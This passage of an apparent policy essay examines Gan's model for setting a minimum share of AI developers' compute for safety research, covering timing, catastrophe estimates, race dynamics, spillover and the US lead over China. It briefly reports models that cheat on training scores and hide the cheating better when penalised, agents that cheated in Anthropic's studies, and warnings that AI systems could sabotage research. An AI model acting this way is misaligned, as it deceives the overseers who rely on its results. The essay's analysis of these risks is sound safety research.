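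Anthropic was above that threshold in the first half of 2026, when its accounts show that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In 2025 the figure was at least 62%, just below the threshold. Based on the 2026 accounts, Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety compute by slowing capability research rather than by giving less compute to customers, who already want more than it can supply.

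But the 73% also includes free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and safety research. Without free access and the roughly 4% that may have gone to safety, about 62% remains. The accounts therefore put Anthropic close to the line but don't show which side it is on.

OpenAI may have crossed that threshold in the other direction. Gan cites estimates that research and development accounted for about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so a rule based on one year's accounts could be wrong the next year.

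### Spending early

For a fixed total loss to customers, giving safety a larger share of compute early on is better than keeping its share constant. Knowledge reduces the hazard in every month after it is gained, so knowledge gained just before the endpoint helps little. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

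In Gan's best plan with customer funding, safety starts with more than a third of compute and falls in steps to 5% when capability is halfway to the endpoint. Progress accelerates so much that this halfway point comes after about 15 of the 18 months. Total compute grows eightfold over the plan, so the final 5% is more chips than the initial share.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather slow capability research late, when risks are higher and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. It criticises constant limits because they add most of the extra time at low capability levels. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout the takeoff period. Productivity would have to more than triple over that period to reverse the argument for early spending. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much stronger models improve safety research,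 which nobody has measured.

### What the catastrophe figures mean

The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% with the 11.5% limit and the best timing. When Gan starts from a probability of 25%, it falls to 14%. The total hazard falls by about half in both cases. Gan assumes both the risks and the effect of safety research, so these results are not estimates of the danger or of what a real policy would achieve.

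The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The same example puts the risk at 40% if the government limits each company's risk and outside assessors check compliance. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The assumed productivity therefore also depends on an uncertain figure, and one that was given for a quite different policy.

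The model doesn't give a best safety share either, because that depends on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers. The table is based on constant shares, with capability research at 50%.

| Services customers lose | Safety share | Customer share | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 19.3% | 40.9% |
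| 69.1% | 45.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |

Someone who thinks a 75% risk of losing control is plausible would presumably accept a loss larger than 11.5%. Under its assumptions, the model can estimate how much each further loss would reduce the risk, but the regulator still has to decide how large a loss to accept.

### When developers race

Gan assumes that one developer obeys a regulator, and represents its rivals only through a deadline that lets no capability level arrive more than 12 months late. In race models, firms choose how careful to be while competing. Gan cites Jensen and colleagues (2023), who let racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), firms or a central planner choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. That model covers the choice between capability and safety research,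 and Gan's adds customers and changes over time.

An invented example shows why a race can leave safety with too little compute. Two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be cautious or fast. The chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out the prize, is 10% if a cautious firm wins and 40% if a fast firm wins. A fast firm beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The table gives a firm's average payoff.

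| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 45 | 18 |
| Firm is fast | 48 | 30 |

Each firm earns more by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both earn 30 when they could have earned 45, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% instead of 10%.

Suppose a catastrophe also lowers each firm's payoff by 50, whoever causes it. Two cautious firms then average 40 each, and a firm that speeds up alone gets 31, so neither has a reason to speed up. But if both firms are already fast, they average 10 each, and a firm that slows down alone gets 1. The firms can therefore stay in a dangerous race even though both would prefer a cautious one.

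Requiring both firms to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety could move them to the better outcome. Each would need evidence that the other was complying, and Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research require verified compute disclosures. A firm that raised its safety share alone might lose to a less careful one. Race models are therefore better for explaining why developers underspend on safety, and Gan's for comparing ways to fund more of it.

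### Does safety compute buy safety?

All these proposals assume that extra safety research reduces danger. Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the hazard, but no one has measured the reduction from a real experiment. A new interpretability method might produce many papers without making a catastrophe any less likely.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a lecture series by a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute, describes models that cheat to get high scores in training. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to the host's summary, none of the available fixes is reliable yet. If current approaches are fundamentally inadequate, running more of the same experiments may add little to safety, though compute could still help researchers test alternatives.

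Gan examines pessimistic cases. In one, safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed. Taking compute from capability research then reduces the hazard less than taking it from customers, because the added risk from longer exposure to existing models outweighs the benefit of more time to learn. Another case combines weak productivity, knowledge that loses value on stronger models, and safety work that advances capabilities. Under one of the chosen plans, the probability of catastrophe in that case is 98%, or more than 99% if danger continues after the endpoint.

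Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can't solve these problems just by training bigger models with more compute. They call for dedicated research and say some problems may need a breakthrough. This is a reason to fund safety separately from capability research, but it doesn't show how much of the money should go to chips.

### Can researchers use more compute?

Safety teams may also be unable to make good use of a sudden increase in compute. Suppose a team of 100 can design and interpret experiments that use 100,000 GPU-hours a week. If the company triples the team's compute to 300,000, the team must leave chips idle, run larger versions of the same experiments, or start work it has no time to examine, so tripling safety's share of compute may hardly speed up its progress.

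MATS Research reported a shortage of senior safety researchers based on its interviews, which supports this concern. But a lack of chips reportedly held back OpenAI's Superalignment team. Teams probably face different limits, which an industry-wide minimum share of compute for safety would not account for.

In Gan's model, part of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and making that part larger can represent a shortage of people or ideas. If it is nine-tenths instead of the main case's half, tripling safety's share of compute raises the rate of safety learning by only 7% instead of 37%. Such a shortage is therefore an argument against relying on chips alone, but it can strengthen the case for slowing capability research, which would still give safety researchers more time to think.

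The main reply is that AI systems that do research can turn compute into labour. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means more of these AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. He is writing about AI research in general, but Anthropic has already used agents for safety experiments. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues reported, $1 million would pay for about 45,000 hours, roughly the number that 23 people work in a year.

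An agent-hour may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's work. The agents in Anthropic's studies worked on problems with a clear score, and some of them cheated. Safety teams also need people to choose questions, design scores that measure the real problem and check surprising results. If agents produce results faster than people can check them, checking becomes the new bottleneck.

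Stronger agents might do more of the safety work, but they could also be harder to trust. The AI Futures Project warns that AI systems may become able to sabotage research and make the next model serve their own aims. To delay that danger, it suggests allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If the rule covered safety research, it would keep safety teams from using the most capable models. The group would prefer to exempt safety research, unless the exemption made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

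### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Capability spillover occurs when safety research also makes models more capable. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, spillover equal to 5% of compute brings the endpoint forward from 33.1 months to 28.2, so a company could meet its safety minimum and still reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than planned.

Spillover also reduces the services customers lose to safety research, because they get better models sooner. A regulator who knew about it could therefore require more safety research for the same loss of services. Gan calculates how close a regulator can get to the best available plan when it has to choose a constant plan without knowing how safety research works. With the 11.5% limit and no spillover, the chosen plan's catastrophe probability is within 0.15 percentage points of the best available. With spillover, the gap can reach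 5.9 points if customers can use the freed chips. On these figures, measuring spillover would help a regulator more than learning whether safety research is unusually weak.

### Would rivals overtake?

Gan's 12-month deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped development. The group puts the current US lead at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and would have less to copy once US development stopped.

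ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow US work closely. Limits on US developers' compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack adds that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so the US could speed up again if China came close.

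The 1.3-month delay from moving ten percentage points of compute to safety is shorter than any of these estimates of the US lead. The 10-month delay that Gan's formula gives for the AI Futures Project's minimums is longer than the current lead, so it is safe only if China slows down too or the US changes course in time. Theft could also erase the lead. If Chinese spies can copy a finished US model, how long US developers stay ahead depends more on their security than on their speed.

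A developer acting alone can give less compute to safety, because its closest competitors may be other US companies. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors when it suspended work on its most capable models. A minimum share that applied to every US developer would remove that disadvantage relative to US competitors, but might still leave them at a disadvantage to Chinese developers.
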